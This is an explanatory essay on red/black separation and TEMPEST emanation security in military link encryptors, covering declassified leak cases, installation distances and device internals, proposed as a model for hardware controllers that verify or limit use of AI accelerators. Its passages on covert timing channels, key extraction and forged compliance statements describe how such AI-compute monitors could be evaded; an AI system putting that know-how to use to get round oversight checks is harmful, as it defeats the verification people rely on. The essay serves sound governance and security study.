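# Red/black separation in military link encryptors as a model for AI chip controls

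## What red and black mean, and what a controller on an AI chip would do

Red/black separation is a rule for designing and installing equipment that handles secrets. Engineers label the circuits, cables and cabinets that carry readable secrets red, and those that carry encrypted or harmless data black. They keep the two groups apart so that a secret can pass from red to black only by being encrypted. The rule matters most in a link encryptor, a box in a communications line that encrypts everything leaving and decrypts everything arriving. Some AI researchers now propose placing a similar box between an AI chip and the outside world to check or limit how the chip's owner uses it. Neither box works if data can bypass it. Designers of military encryptors have worked on that problem since the Second World War, and part of what they learned is now public.

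### One message through a link encryptor

A teleprinter of the 1940s sends each character as five on-or-off pulses. When the operator types the letter A, whose code is 11000, the pulses enter the encryptor on its red side. A paper tape of random characters, the key, moves forward one step and supplies five more bits, say 01101. The encryptor combines the two sets by exclusive-or, which gives 1 where the bits differ and 0 where they match. The result, 10101, is the code for Y, and it leaves on the black side. The receiving station has a copy of the tape, so its encryptor combines 10101 with the same 01101 and recovers 11000, the letter A.

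The sender computes c = p ⊕ k and the receiver computes p = c ⊕ k, where p is the plaintext (the readable text), k is the key and c is the ciphertext (the encrypted text).

An interceptor who taps the black line sees a Y. For each of the 32 possible five-pulse characters, exactly one key character would have turned it into a Y. If the tape is truly random and the operators never use it twice, all 32 key characters are equally likely, so the Y gives the interceptor no information about which letter the operator typed, no matter how much computing power is available.

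That proof is about c, a string of ones and zeros, but the wire carries a voltage. Suppose, for illustration, that the encryptor sends a 1 as one volt and a 0 as zero volts, and that stray coupling inside the case leaks the red signal p into the output circuit at a hundredth of its full strength. The voltage on the line is then c + 0.01p, so the five pulses are 1.01, 0.01, 1.00, 0.00 and 1.00 volts. The distant teleprinter rounds them to 10101 and works perfectly. An interceptor with a more precise instrument subtracts the rounded values and is left with 0.01, 0.01, 0, 0, 0, which is the letter A. A stronger cipher would not prevent this, because the interceptor recovers the letter without breaking the cipher.

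Data can leave a device by routes other than its output wire. When a relay or a transistor switches, it draws a pulse of current, which makes the supply voltage dip slightly. If the pulses depend on the data, so do the dips, and anyone on the same power circuit can record them. A changing current also produces an electromagnetic field, so every red wire is a weak radio transmitter. Leakage along power cords, signal lines, pipes and other metal is called *conducted*, and leakage through the air is called *radiated*. *TEMPEST*, a declassified article from the US National Security Agency (NSA), reports that radiated signals can travel half a mile or more in some cases, and conducted ones a mile or more. The agency's history of the problem starts in 1943, when a Bell Laboratories researcher accidentally found that he could read messages from spikes on a distant oscilloscope.

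### The official terms

In its glossary, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines the *RED/BLACK concept* as the separation of circuits, components, equipment and systems that handle classified plaintext as electrical signals from those that handle unclassified information in the same form. NIST applies the black label wherever national security information "is encrypted or is not processed", so a black line, such as an ordinary office telephone line, can carry unencrypted information as long as none of it is classified. Outside government, red circuits handle unencrypted sensitive data or keys, and black circuits carry only encrypted or non-sensitive data.

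NIST defines *TEMPEST* as a name for the investigation, study and control of compromising emanations. Its *compromising emanations* entry defines these as unintentional signals that would disclose the information inside a piece of equipment to someone who intercepted and analysed them. *MIL-HDBK-232A*, a US military handbook on installing such equipment, treats TEMPEST and red/black separation as related but distinct, though people often use the terms interchangeably. It warns that a facility with proper red/black separation may still have TEMPEST faults. Red/black separation governs where circuits go and what may connect to what, while TEMPEST work deals with the signals that physically escape. For example, a red cable can run in its own duct, well away from every black one, and still radiate through a window.

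The red/black distinction also applies to keys, as the teleprinter example shows. Any two of p, k and c determine the third. The interceptor already has c from the black line, so a leak of k does exactly as much damage as a leak of p. The key tape reader is therefore red, like the keyboard. In a machine that generates its key stream from a stored setting, a leaked setting is worse than a leaked message, because it exposes all the traffic that the setting protects. NSA's article ranks the reconstruction of the daily keying variables as the worst outcome.

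A black key is one that has been encrypted with another key. NIST defines a *RED key* as one that either lacks approved encryption or is encrypted but stored in the same place as the key that decrypts it. In the second case, anyone who steals a loading device containing both keys can decrypt the first, so the encryption doesn't protect it.

### Leaks by accident and leaks on purpose

Compromising emanations are one kind of *side channel*. According to NIST's *side channel* entry, such a channel lets an attacker infer a secret from the incidental effects of a computation, such as its duration, power draw or radiation. The machine's owner does not want this leak. An engineer can close the channel by making the effect weak enough or independent of the secret.

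In a *covert channel*, the sender leaks information on purpose. NIST defines a covert channel as an unintended or unauthorised channel through which two cooperating parties pass information in violation of a system's security policy. One common kind is what NIST calls a *covert timing channel*, in which the sender varies its own use of a shared resource and the receiver reads the variation in response times. For example, a program inside a guarded computer could send encrypted packets to the outside, leaving a gap of one millisecond to signal a 0 and two milliseconds to signal a 1. Encryption hides the contents of the packets but doesn't change the gaps. At an average of 1.5 milliseconds per bit, the program could send about 670 bits a second. A 256-bit key would take less than half a second to send, while a terabyte of data would take some 380 years. Channels this slow are a serious threat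 to keys but only a minor one to large amounts of data, unless the sender has many links to use or can switch much faster.

The distinction matters for the comparison with AI chips because a defence that works against accidental leaks may fail against deliberate ones. A designer can weaken an accidental leak until noise hides it, but a sender who is cooperating with the receiver can repeat each bit until the receiver can detect it, or look for another effect that nobody thought to suppress.

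NIST's *Data Diode* entry defines a data diode as a device that lets data travel in only one direction. Its *unidirectional gateway* entry describes a stricter form, in which the hardware is physically unable to send anything back to the source network. Ordinary network protocols require replies, so software on each side has to imitate the device at the other end. A diode controls only the direction of travel, so it does not stop a secret from leaving in the permitted direction. A link encryptor cannot rely on a diode for its main traffic, because messages have to pass both ways.

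*Complete mediation* comes from operating systems theory. It is the third of eight design principles for protection mechanisms in Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), and it requires a check on every access to every object. The teaching page *Saltzer and Schroeder Principles* calls it the core of access control today. In hardware, it means that no data can enter or leave a component without passing the control point. In an encryptor the control point is the cipher, so the stray coupling that produced 1.01 volts is a failure of complete mediation, even though no circuit diagram showed that path. Some encryptors also have a *bypass*, a deliberate path that carries limited unencrypted control data around the cipher, such as an address that the network has to read. Designers have to guard this exception separately.

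Saltzer and Schroeder also explained why testing misses such paths. Normal use does not exercise an unwanted path, so the equipment appears to work, as the distant teleprinter did. They concluded that people have to inspect a protection mechanism line by line and part by part, which is practical only if the mechanism is small and simple. Even then, proving that no unauthorised path exists requires thinking of every possible path, which they acknowledged is hard.

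### An accelerator and its controller

An accelerator is a chip, such as a GPU, built for the arithmetic of training and using AI. Its data, including a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), sits in high-bandwidth memory close to the processor. On Nvidia's chips, NVLink connects neighbouring accelerators, and PCIe connects each accelerator to the host computer and, through a network card, to the rest of the data centre. For the H100, which is slower than newer Nvidia chips, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) gives rates of about 3,000 gigabytes a second to memory, 900 over NVLink and 128 over PCIe.

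An interposed controller would sit on these paths and observe, encrypt or block the data passing through. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes one called flexHEG. An auditable *guarantee processor* would sit between the accelerator and everything outside it, in one version using an *interlock* on the data path. A *secure enclosure* would protect both chips from tampering.

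Suppose one state assures another that it trained a model with less than an agreed amount of computation. Guarantee processors on all the accelerators involved would measure the work, exchange authenticated messages and sign a statement that the total stayed under the limit, without revealing the exact figure or anything about the model. They could also enforce the limit by refusing to continue past it. Either the chip's owner alone or a group of states could have the power to set the rules.

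### What each device protects

Security engineers usually sort their aims into three properties. *Confidentiality* means only authorised people can read the information. *Integrity* means only authorised people can change it. *Availability* means authorised people can use it when they need to. Saltzer and Schroeder listed the corresponding failures as unauthorised release, modification and denial of use.

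Red/black separation serves the first of these. If an encryptor fails and sends nothing, the users lose their link but their secrets are safe, and a designer can reasonably prefer that to a failure that leaks them. Modern encryptors often use cryptography to detect altered messages as well, but keeping red wires away from black ones does little to stop someone on the black side from corrupting the traffic.

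A controller on an accelerator needs all three, and integrity comes first. Its signed statement can be trusted only if the measurements behind it are true and nobody has altered the rules or the software that checks them. Confidentiality also matters, because the developer wants to keep the model secret from both thieves and the foreign state checking the promise. The controller's signing key, which is red in the encryptor's sense, must stay secret too. Anyone who extracts it can forge statements, so a loss of confidentiality becomes a loss of integrity. Petrie and Aarne therefore ask for a guarantee processor that can do its cryptography without leaking secrets through timing or power use.

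Availability is harder to ensure for the controller than for the encryptor. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of proposals for monitoring AI chips, notes that an enclosed guarantee processor is a single point of failure. Some shutdowns would also be deliberate. Petrie and colleagues suggest that the processor could stop the accelerator if the owner failed to install a firmware update every three months or so. A fault in that mechanism and an abuse of it would look much the same to the owner of an expensive data centre.

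These differences arise because the two devices face different adversaries. Saltzer and Schroeder called an act unauthorised when it goes against the wishes of the person who controls the information. That definition suits a link encryptor, because the army owns both the secrets and the box, and the enemy is outside. Everything red is trusted and everything beyond the black connector is not, so the boundary between red and black is also the boundary of trust. For an accelerator under an international agreement, no single party controls the rules. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) sets two requirements for a device that would record the traffic of a whole data centre. The operator must not be able to hide significant amounts of information in the monitored traffic, and the inspecting party must not be able to extract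 the operator's proprietary data through the device.

The accelerator is red to its owner because it holds secrets, and the inspector can't trust it because the owner may have programmed it to cheat. The encryptor's designers worried mainly about a red side that leaked by accident, but the controller's designers have to assume that the red side may be deliberately sending information to an outside receiver set up to detect the signal. They also have to protect the red side's secrets from the inspector. Which parts of the encryptor's separation would help such a controller, and which problems would remain?

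## Declassified records: the leaks that were found and the rules they produced

Many of the rules for separating red and black originated in tests in which someone read a message that the cipher should have hidden. The main public account is NSA's TEMPEST article, which *The Discovery of TEMPEST* (Schneier, 2009) credits to Jeffrey Friedman and dates to summer 1972. NSA redacted much of the second half before releasing it, but the early cases are intact and most include distances.

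### Bell Laboratories and the building across the street

The spikes on the Bell oscilloscope in 1943 came from the 131-B2 mixer. According to the history website Cipher Machines and Cryptology, the mixer used the random-tape method that turned the letter A into a Y. The US Army and Navy used this method on their main secure teleprinter links, and Bell had assured them that the mixer was secure.

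Bell reported the leak to the Signal Corps, the Army's communications branch. Its officers doubted that anyone could exploit such small signals outside a laboratory and asked for proof. Bell's engineers moved into a building on Varick Street in New York, across the road and about 80 feet from a Signal Corps cipher centre, and recorded signals for about an hour. Three or four hours later, they had recovered about 75% of the plaintext. NSA says analysts have rarely matched that speed since.

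The article does not explain how the signals crossed Varick Street. They most likely radiated through the air, since the engineers were in a separate building, although a shared power or telephone line could also have carried them. Crypto Museum, another history website, traces the radiation to relays in the connected teleprinter equipment. Five relays represented each character, and they did not all operate at the same instant, so a listener could work out the character from the small burst of radio noise each relay gave off.

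Over about the next six months, Bell identified three phenomena and proposed three remedies. *Shielding* meant enclosing the equipment in metal to contain magnetic fields and radiation through space. *Filtering* was meant to stop signals escaping along power and signal lines. *Masking* meant hiding the signal among others, and Bell intended it mostly for radiation. Bell then built a modified mixer, the 131-A-1, with shielding and filters. To contain the signals, the engineers had to enclose almost the whole machine, which trapped heat, made repairs very hard and kept operators away from the controls. The Army would also have had to send every mixer back for rebuilding.

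The Signal Corps turned it down. Instead it warned commanders to control a zone about 100 feet in diameter around each communications centre. At Varick Street, that 50-foot radius would have covered the pavement outside but not the building opposite, where Bell had just read the traffic from 80 feet away. The services did nothing more about the problem for about seven years, during which the wartime staff went home and the files were scattered or destroyed.

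### Leaks along the signal line

In 1951 the CIA was experimenting with the same mixer and reported that it had read plaintext about a quarter of a mile down the signal line. A zone of any practical size would not have contained this leak, because the signal was conducted along the wire and could be tapped at the far end. It weakened less with distance than a radio wave, which spreads out in all directions.

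Engineers fitted filters to the mixer's power and signal lines, and NSA judges that these worked fairly well on conducted signals. A low-pass filter passes slow changes in voltage and blocks fast ones. Teleprinter pulses are slow and the spikes from switching relays are fast, so the filter can remove most of each spike and leave the message.

A filter can't remove a leak that changes as slowly as the message does. In the earlier example of c + 0.01p, the ciphertext and the leaked plaintext change at the same speed, so a filter that passes one also passes the other.

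In his memoir *Spycatcher* (1987), the former MI5 officer Peter Wright described a similar leak that British intelligence found in the early 1960s on a line from the French embassy in London. While studying the embassy's enciphered traffic, Wright and his colleagues noticed a faint second signal, which turned out to be the plaintext, sent down the same wire by the embassy's cipher machine. The story rests on one participant's memory, but it is a rare public account of one government using such a leak to read another's messages. In the Bell and CIA cases, Americans were testing American equipment.

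### Controlled space and the radiation limits

The new filters did not stop radiation through the air. The Armed Forces Security Agency, the NSA's predecessor, therefore wrote to all US signals intelligence units with three options. A unit could control a zone of 200 feet in every direction around its cipher centre, run at least ten teleprinters at once so that their signals masked each other, or obtain a waiver for operational need. NSA admits that the 200-foot figure was "quite arbitrary"; it was the largest zone that most stations could maintain. The agency thought that interception from outside the zone would be extremely difficult with the instruments of the day, but had no hard evidence that it was impractical.

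Decibels (dB) make these measures comparable. If one voltage or field strength is r times another, the difference is 20 log₁₀ r decibels, so a signal cut to a tenth is 20 dB weaker and one cut to a hundredth is 40 dB weaker. In open air, well away from the source, the field halves each time the distance doubles, a loss of about 6 dB. Moving an interceptor from Bell's 80 feet to 200 feet weakens the signal he receives by only 8 dB, which a better antenna could recover.

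Running ten teleprinters gives about as much. If all ten radiate equally, the other nine together put out nine times the power of the one the interceptor wants, or 9.5 dB more. Tripling the distance would weaken the signal by the same amount. Masking also works only if the interceptor can't tell the machines apart, and ten mechanical devices are unlikely to have identical timing.

In 1958 a new radiation policy, NAG-1, set a limit of 50 feet. A limit that short has to be met mostly by the equipment, because reducing a half-mile range to 50 feet means weakening the source by about 34 dB, which guards and fences can't do.

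### Attempts to make the machines quieter

While the agency's engineers dealt with the mixer, they tested every other cipher machine they had, and all of them radiated. They also found a new leak through the power line in rotor machines, which scramble letters with wired wheels that turn as the operator types. The line's voltage fluctuated with the number of wheels moving. This leak, called *power line modulation*, gave away information about the key because the pattern of movement depends on the machine's secret setting.

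By 1955 engineers had tried several ways to stop the signals at their source. One was to make all of a teleprinter's relays operate together, giving one large spike per character instead of five small ones. The size of the spike still changed with each character, and analysts could still read the text quickly. If the five relays had been identical, the size would have shown only how many had switched. There would have been six possible sizes for 32 characters, and an interceptor would have learned about 2.2 of the 5 bits. Real relays presumably differed enough to tell apart, and ordinary language lets an analyst fill in many of the gaps.

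Another attempt used ten wires instead of five, balanced so that every character would radiate in the same way, but it failed because the engineers could not keep the wires balanced in practice. The amount of suppression depends on how closely the opposing fields match. A 1% mismatch leaves a hundredth of the original field, a 40 dB reduction, while a 10% mismatch gives only 20 dB. The engineers also tried replacing the electrical parts with hydraulic ones, and running the machines from batteries and motor generators. None of it worked very well. NSA acknowledges that during this period its people improved faster at reading the signals than at suppressing them.

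Machines were later found to leak through sound as well. A microphone outside the room was rarely a danger, and even a sheet of paper in front of a keyboard usually spoiled the recording. Inside the room, ordinary microphones planted to overhear conversation could pick up machine noise clearly enough for an eavesdropper to recover the text. Acoustic tiles made this easier because they removed echoes that would have blurred the recording.

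Using smaller voltages became the standard way to reduce emissions. By 1987, the Department of Defense's *RED/BLACK Engineering-Installation Guidelines* (*MIL-HDBK-232A*) took low-level signalling as its starting assumption. It rated connections between red devices as low risk below 6 volts and required extra protection above that, such as individually shielded wires in metal conduit. The common RS-232C connection for computer equipment allowed up to 15 volts. Going from 15 volts to 6 reduces everything the wire radiates by 8 dB, even without a shield.

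The preferred form was also *balanced*, meaning that each signal has its own return wire twisted around it. The return current runs the other way, so its magnetic field cancels most of the first wire's field. The ten-wire teleprinter used the same idea, but the two sides are much easier to match when each signal is balanced separately. The handbook warned installers about older machines that the services had converted to low-level working. In some of them, a converter on the signal line lowered the voltage outside the machine while the circuits inside still ran at the old voltage.

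### Spacing between equipment and cables

The 1987 handbook turned these lessons into instructions with distances that an installer could measure. In 1995 NSTISSC, the US government committee on the security of national security systems, did the same for a wider range of sites in *RED/BLACK Installation Guidance* (NSTISSAM TEMPEST/2-95). CNSSAM TEMPEST/1-13 has since replaced the 1995 guidance, so the distances below describe practice in the late 1980s and the 1990s.

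| What has to be apart | Department of Defense | NSTISSC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Red and black equipment, where the red equipment has passed the strictest emission tests | 2 inches (5 cm) | 50 cm |
| Red and black equipment, where it has not | 6 feet (1.8 m), with the encryptor in the middle | 1 m |
| Red and black cables | 2 inches (5 cm) | 5 cm |
| Red and black cables side by side over a long run | 6 inches (15 cm) beyond 100 feet | 15 cm beyond 30 m |

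Cables need more space on long parallel runs because every metre that two wires spend side by side transfers a little more of one signal into the other. Where they cross at right angles, the magnetic field of one wire drives almost no current along the other, and the Department of Defense allowed a gap as small as 1 inch.

The required separation is 2 inches in one row and a metre or more in the next because the rows cover different equipment. The short distance in the 1987 handbook applies to equipment that has passed emission tests, uses low voltages and connects through shielded cable. Its metal case blocks most of the signal before it reaches the gap. Untested equipment may leak strongly through its case, display or cords, and the installer doesn't know how much, so the distance has to make up for shielding that may be missing.

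Inside a room, the extra distance weakens the signal more than the 6 dB rule predicts. That rule holds in the *far field*, beyond roughly a sixth of a wavelength from the source. At 10 MHz the wavelength is 30 metres, so anything within about 5 metres is in the *near field*, where the field of a small source can fall with the cube of the distance. Doubling the distance there reduces the signal by up to 18 dB. Moving from 5 centimetres to 1 metre, a factor of 20, reduces it by 26 dB under the far-field rule and by as much as 78 dB under the near-field rule. The true figure for a computer is somewhere between the two, because a cabinet half a metre wide is not a small source at a distance of 5 centimetres.

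The 1987 handbook and the 1995 guidance give different separation distances for tested equipment. Two machines 2 inches apart would satisfy the handbook but fall well short of the 50 centimetres in the guidance. NSTISSC attributed its revision to changed policy and emerging technology, without tying this particular number to either. It also told installers not to apply the numbers mechanically. A certified government specialist had to review each site and choose the measures it needed before anyone could commit money.

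The specialist first asked how much *inspectable space* surrounded the equipment. This was a later version of the old 200-foot zone, defined as the space in which interception isn't practical, or in which the authorities have the legal power to find and remove a listening device. NSTISSC sorted sites into those with less than 20 metres of inspectable space, those with 20 to 100 metres and those with more. It also sorted red equipment into three grades by how much it radiated, which produced nine sets of recommendations.

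NSTISSC did not require red processors to be separated from black equipment at sites with more than 100 metres of inspectable space. It still required them to be separated from black wires that left the space or connected to a radio transmitter, because a red signal picked up by black equipment does harm only if a conductor carries it out or a transmitter broadcasts it. For the same reason, most sites had to keep red processors at least 3 metres from any transmitter.

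### Power, grounds and fibre

Power line modulation and the CIA's conducted signals both led to the rule that red equipment should not share an unprotected power feed with black equipment. Where red machines had not passed emission tests, the Department of Defense divided the supply into red power and black power, each with its own panel and conduit. An installer could create red power by fitting filters to the lines serving the red machines. The typical filter described in the handbook weakens signals by at least 100 dB between 14 kHz and 1 GHz.

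The wheels of the rotor machines step at about typing speed, a few times a second, and a filter that passes mains power at 60 cycles a second will also pass the slower fluctuations they cause. A motor generator handles these fluctuations better. The mains powers a motor, which turns a shaft that drives a generator supplying the red equipment. If the shaft has a non-conducting section, no electrical path connects the two sides, and the weight of the spinning parts evens out small changes in load. NSTISSC cautioned that a motor and generator sharing one conducting shaft and one housing may not provide this isolation.

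Some safeguards turned out to interfere with each other. Two filters in series behave as one filter with different characteristics, so adding a second can weaken the protection. Battery-backed supplies often have a mode that connects the load straight to the mains if the supply fails, which keeps the machines running but removes the isolation. The 1987 handbook forbids this mode for red equipment.

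Ground connections are easier to overlook, since people think of the ground as a place where signals disappear. Current sent along a signal wire has to return, and if red and black equipment share part of the return path, the red current shifts the voltage that the black equipment treats as zero. If a red circuit sends 20 milliamps, an ordinary teleprinter current, through a shared ground wire with a resistance of 0.1 ohms, the voltage along that wire changes by 2 millivolts with every pulse. That is about 70 dB below a 6-volt black signal and too small to affect any black machine, but it still puts a copy of the red message on a black circuit.

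The RS-232C standard had this flaw because it tied the signal return to the safety ground. The Department of Defense warned that red data could therefore appear in the black area. Its remedy was to remove the link, give each signal its own return wire, and connect every machine by a short wire to a broad copper sheet or grid under the floor or overhead. The safety ground, which exists to trip a circuit breaker after an electrical fault, stayed separate.

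Optical fibre avoids most of these problems because it carries light and has no metal to conduct a current. NSTISSC allowed red and black fibres to run in the same duct, which it did not allow for wires, provided that no single cable contained both. It also set conditions about metal, because some cables contain a steel strengthening wire that can pick up a signal and carry it away. The electronics that convert signals to light and back can also radiate. A fibre carrying plaintext still needs physical protection along its whole length, because an intruder can tap it.

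A short piece of fibre also solves the problem that the line filter could not. An *optical isolator* turns an electrical signal into light, passes it through a gap and rebuilds the electrical signal on the other side. One type regenerates each pulse from scratch, so it would turn inputs of 1.01 volts and 0.01 volts into a clean 1 and a clean 0, removing the extra hundredth of a volt that spelled out the letter A. According to NSTISSC, good isolators provide more than 120 dB of isolation at frequencies from direct current to 10 GHz.

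Where the fibre goes through a metal shield, it passes along a metal tube too narrow for radio waves of the relevant frequencies to enter. The Department of Defense made the tube five times as long as it is wide, which attenuates signals well below its cutoff frequency by about 136 dB. The handbook puts that cutoff at roughly 1 GHz for a half-inch tube, which looks like a mistake. Its own rule that the cutoff wavelength is twice the width gives about 12 GHz, which fits the 10 GHz in the 1995 guidance.

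### Accounting for every conductor

Separation also fails when somebody plugs a cord into the wrong socket. Communications centres used patch panels, boards of sockets that let operators swap out failed equipment, and one cord from a red socket to a black one would bypass the encryptor. The Department of Defense suggested placing the red and black panels further apart than the longest available cord, which was usually 6 feet. If the room was too small, installers could use plugs that didn't fit the other panel's sockets. As a last resort, they could wire the two panels differently, so that a wrong connection swapped the timing signal with the one that triggers resynchronisation. The encryptor would then keep trying to resynchronise and never send anything.

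Every conductor entering the building, including water pipes and telephone and alarm cables, had to pass through a single metal plate, where installers could filter or isolate it. This applies what Saltzer and Schroeder call complete mediation to a building, and it is practical because an inspector has only one wall to check. Spare wires had to be grounded, and somebody had to keep a list of what each wire was for. A telephone can pass the sound of the room to an outside line even with its receiver down, so the handbook recommends a plug that users pull out after each call.

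Some red equipment has to send control signals to black equipment without going through the cipher. The handbook permits this through a relay or an optical isolator at the boundary, ideally beside the encryptor, and installers had to make sure that nothing could get around the isolator. The isolator controls the electrical path but does not restrict what the red equipment sends over it. Designers had to address that problem, known as bypass, with circuits inside the encryptor.

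On the local networks of the 1980s, many machines shared one cable, and each could receive everything the others sent. The Department of Defense concluded that the security technology of the time could not separate red from black on such a cable, so the whole network was red if it carried any classified plaintext.

### A small room, worked through

Suppose an installer has to fit a red computer, an encryptor and a black modem, each half a metre wide, into one room. The computer is an ordinary commercial model untested for emissions. Under the 1987 rules, the computer and the modem each go 3 feet (0.9 metres) from the encryptor, on opposite sides. All equipment also stands 3 feet from the walls so that inspectors can look behind it. Four gaps of 0.9 metres and three half-metre boxes need a room 5.1 metres long.

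The data cable from the computer to the encryptor is red, and the one from the encryptor to the modem is black. Each has its own metal conduit. The modem is at the end of the room where the outside line comes in, so no black cable has to pass the computer. The computer gets its power through a filter from a red panel at its end of the room, and the modem uses a black panel at the other end. If a power cable has to cross a data cable of the other colour, they cross at a right angle with at least an inch between them. The computer, encryptor and modem cases all have short connections to the copper sheet under the floor.

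With tested equipment, the gaps beside the encryptor shrink to 2 inches and the room to about 3.4 metres. The computer and the modem are then 60 centimetres apart, which narrowly meets the 50-centimetre minimum in the NSTISSC guidance. If the reviewing specialist treats the encryptor as a red processor too, the modem must be 50 centimetres from it, and the room grows to 3.85 metres.

The example below estimates how far away an interceptor has to be. It assumes that the untested computer's signal, measured 1 metre away, is 60 dB stronger than the weakest signal an interceptor can use. That figure is invented, but the shielding figures come from the Department of Defense, which expected 100 dB or better from a shield built along with a new facility and about 60 dB from one added later. The margins below follow the far-field rule and ignore any loss in ordinary walls.

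| Interceptor's distance | No shield | Shield added later (60 dB) | Shield built in (100 dB) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 m | +60 dB | 0 dB | −40 dB |
| 20 m | +34 dB | −26 dB | −66 dB |
| 100 m | +20 dB | −40 dB | −80 dB |

A positive number means that the interceptor can read the signal. Without a shield, he can read it from anywhere within a kilometre. To match a 100 dB shield by distance alone, the owner would have to push him back from 1 metre to 100 kilometres. Relying on distance is practical only for the first few tens of metres, because each further 6 dB requires doubling the distance.

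A shield has the opposite weakness, because it can't stop a signal that leaves on a wire running through it. Suppose the room has 100 dB walls, but a hundredth of the red voltage gets onto the modem's line, as in the teleprinter example. That leak is only 40 dB down, and thicker walls don't reduce it. The last 60 dB of the walls are worth paying for only if the line has its own isolator and the power feed has a filter or motor generator of similar quality.

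### What the public record leaves out

The declassified accounts contain little about how often anyone exploited these leaks. NSA's evidence of foreign interception is suggestive but all circumstantial. In 1962 an American officer in Japan found a concealed antenna under the eaves of a hospital about 100 feet from his cipher centre, well inside the 200-foot zone he was inspecting. It was gone by the next day. Another antenna on the hospital roof pointed straight at the centre, while all the ones around it pointed at Tokyo.

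In 1964 searchers found more than 40 microphones in the US embassy in Moscow. They also found a large metal grid buried in the ceiling above the communications area, with a wire leading away from it. A 1954 Soviet standard set stricter interference limits for teleprinters than for industrial motors, which are far noisier, suggesting that Soviet engineers already knew teleprinter emissions could reveal messages. None of this evidence shows that anyone recovered a message. A successful interception would leave no trace at the victim's end, so only the other side's archives could show how many there were.

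The technical record also has gaps. In the NSA article, most or all of the text under the headings "Seismics", "Flooding" and "Anomalies" has been removed, and the agency still withholds parts of both volumes of the lectures by Boak (1973), in *A History of U.S. Communications Security*. The distances in the installation guides are public, but the emission limits behind them are not. NSTISSC listed the standard that defined its three equipment grades as confidential. An outsider can therefore copy the 50-centimetre distance but cannot calculate what signal remains there, or whether that distance would suit a machine much more powerful than a 1990s computer. Published laboratory experiments supply some of the missing measurements.

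## Built devices: how the two sides were kept apart inside the box

The installation rules could require 6 feet between red and black equipment, but an encryptor has to contain both red and black circuits. The KG-84, a link encryptor that NSA developed in the early 1980s for US and NATO forces, measures 38 by 19.5 by 19 centimetres. Plaintext goes in and ciphertext comes out through the same rear panel. Designers couldn't rely on distance at that scale, so they used metal walls, separate power supplies and isolating components.

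### Walls and seams

Crypto Museum's *KG-84* describes an opened unit board by board. Internal walls divide its cast aluminium case into shielded compartments. The three in the centre hold the red circuits, the black circuits and the interface between them. The boards plug into two backplanes (panels of connected sockets) at the bottom of the case, one red and one black. On a single backplane, red and black signals would run a few millimetres apart, which the cable rules were meant to prevent. Each side also has its own power supply, timing board and input/output board. A bridge board connects the two sides, and part of it sits under its own metal cover.

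Gabrielson, in *TEMPEST and RED/BLACK Mechanical Design*, treats this layout as normal for encryption equipment and adds a third section for the circuits that handle keys. He wants the same partitions in the chassis, the motherboard and the individual boards. A metal wall stops at the surface of a circuit board, but signals can pass under it through the board's inner layers. Designers therefore extend the wall down with a "picket fence", a row of closely spaced grounded connections through the board.

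Seams are the weak points of any such enclosure. By a common engineering estimate, a narrow slot of length L reduces radiation of wavelength λ by roughly 20 log₁₀(λ/2L) decibels. If the screws holding a cover are 3 centimetres apart and the metal doesn't quite touch between them, each slot reduces radiation by about 54 dB at 10 MHz but only 14 dB at 1 GHz. Gabrielson's covers fit into grooves and press on a conductive gasket that fills the gap. Their screws often have to be tightened to a specified torque, because a gasket crushed too far shields much less effectively.

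### The red connector and the keys

The KIV-7, which replaced the KG-84 in the mid-1990s, is the size of a CD-ROM drive. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *KIV-7 Embeddable KG-84 COMSEC Module* (1998) lists every contact on its two 37-pin data connectors. The red connector has sockets where the black one has pins, so a cable made for one won't plug into the other. Communications centres used mismatched plugs on their patch panels for the same reason.

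Plaintext normally arrives on a balanced pair of wires. The receiving circuit responds only to the voltage difference between them, so it ignores any voltage that both have picked up. Users can also select RS-232, which uses a single wire and a shared return. The red connector has wires that command the unit to erase its keys or to operate remotely, and the black connector has no equivalent.

Keys enter through a third connector, on the front panel. A KG-84 key has 120 secret bits and 8 check bits. The check bits catch loading errors, and a key garbled at random has about a 1 in 256 chance of passing. The KG-84 keeps up to four traffic keys in battery-backed memory, and a switch erases them instantly.

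The KIV-7 holds up to ten traffic keys. According to Crypto Museum's *KIV-7*, the unit encrypts them with a random key that it generates and stores in a removable plastic token, the *crypto ignition key*. While the token is in place, the traffic keys are red under the NIST definition, because the key that decrypts them is in the same box. When the operator removes the token, they become black, and a thief who steals only the box can't read them. Neither the box nor the token is classified by itself, but users have to treat the two together as classified.

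Later equipment kept this method. The KG-175F, a current network encryptor in the TACLANE family, also becomes unusable and unclassified when its token is removed, according to NATO's *TACLANE FLEX (KG-175F)*. The token protects a unit in storage but not one in operation, which must have the decrypted keys available to work.

### The bridge to the black side

The KG-84's cipher logic is in the red section because it handles both the plaintext and the key. Only ciphertext, timing and control signals need to cross to the black side, and incoming ciphertext crosses the other way. The boundary therefore comes just after the cipher, where a designer has the fewest wires to isolate.

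An optical isolator can carry data across this boundary as light. Gabrielson's *Designing Power Supplies Intended For TEMPEST Equipment* gives a reverse isolation of 80 to 90 dB for these isolators, well below the 120 dB that NSTISSC later attributed to good ones. At 80 dB, a 5-volt signal on one side produces an unwanted signal of half a millivolt on the other.

A transformer is the main alternative. Alternating current in one coil creates a changing magnetic field, which drives a current in a second coil with no wire between them. A steady voltage creates no changing field, so a transformer can't pass a long run of ones unless the sender first encodes them as an alternating signal. A transformer suits a clock signal, which alternates constantly.

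Crypto Museum doesn't identify the isolating parts on the KG-84's bridge. Optical isolators like Gabrielson's could have carried the data, since they work up to about 500 kHz and the KG-84 runs at a maximum of 64,000 bits a second. They are too slow for its 6.144 MHz oscillator, so if the designers used them for the data, they must have divided the clock down first or sent it across some other way. The clock needs as much care as the data, because it reaches both sides and any red signal it picked up would go straight to the black circuits.

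### Separate power and grounds

An isolator is of little use if the circuits on either side of it share a power supply. The KG-84 has a main supply followed by separate red and black ones. The KIV-7 takes a single 5-volt supply, but its red and black connectors each have their own +5-volt and −6-volt pins. The unit must therefore divide the power internally, though the Joint Chiefs of Staff don't explain how.

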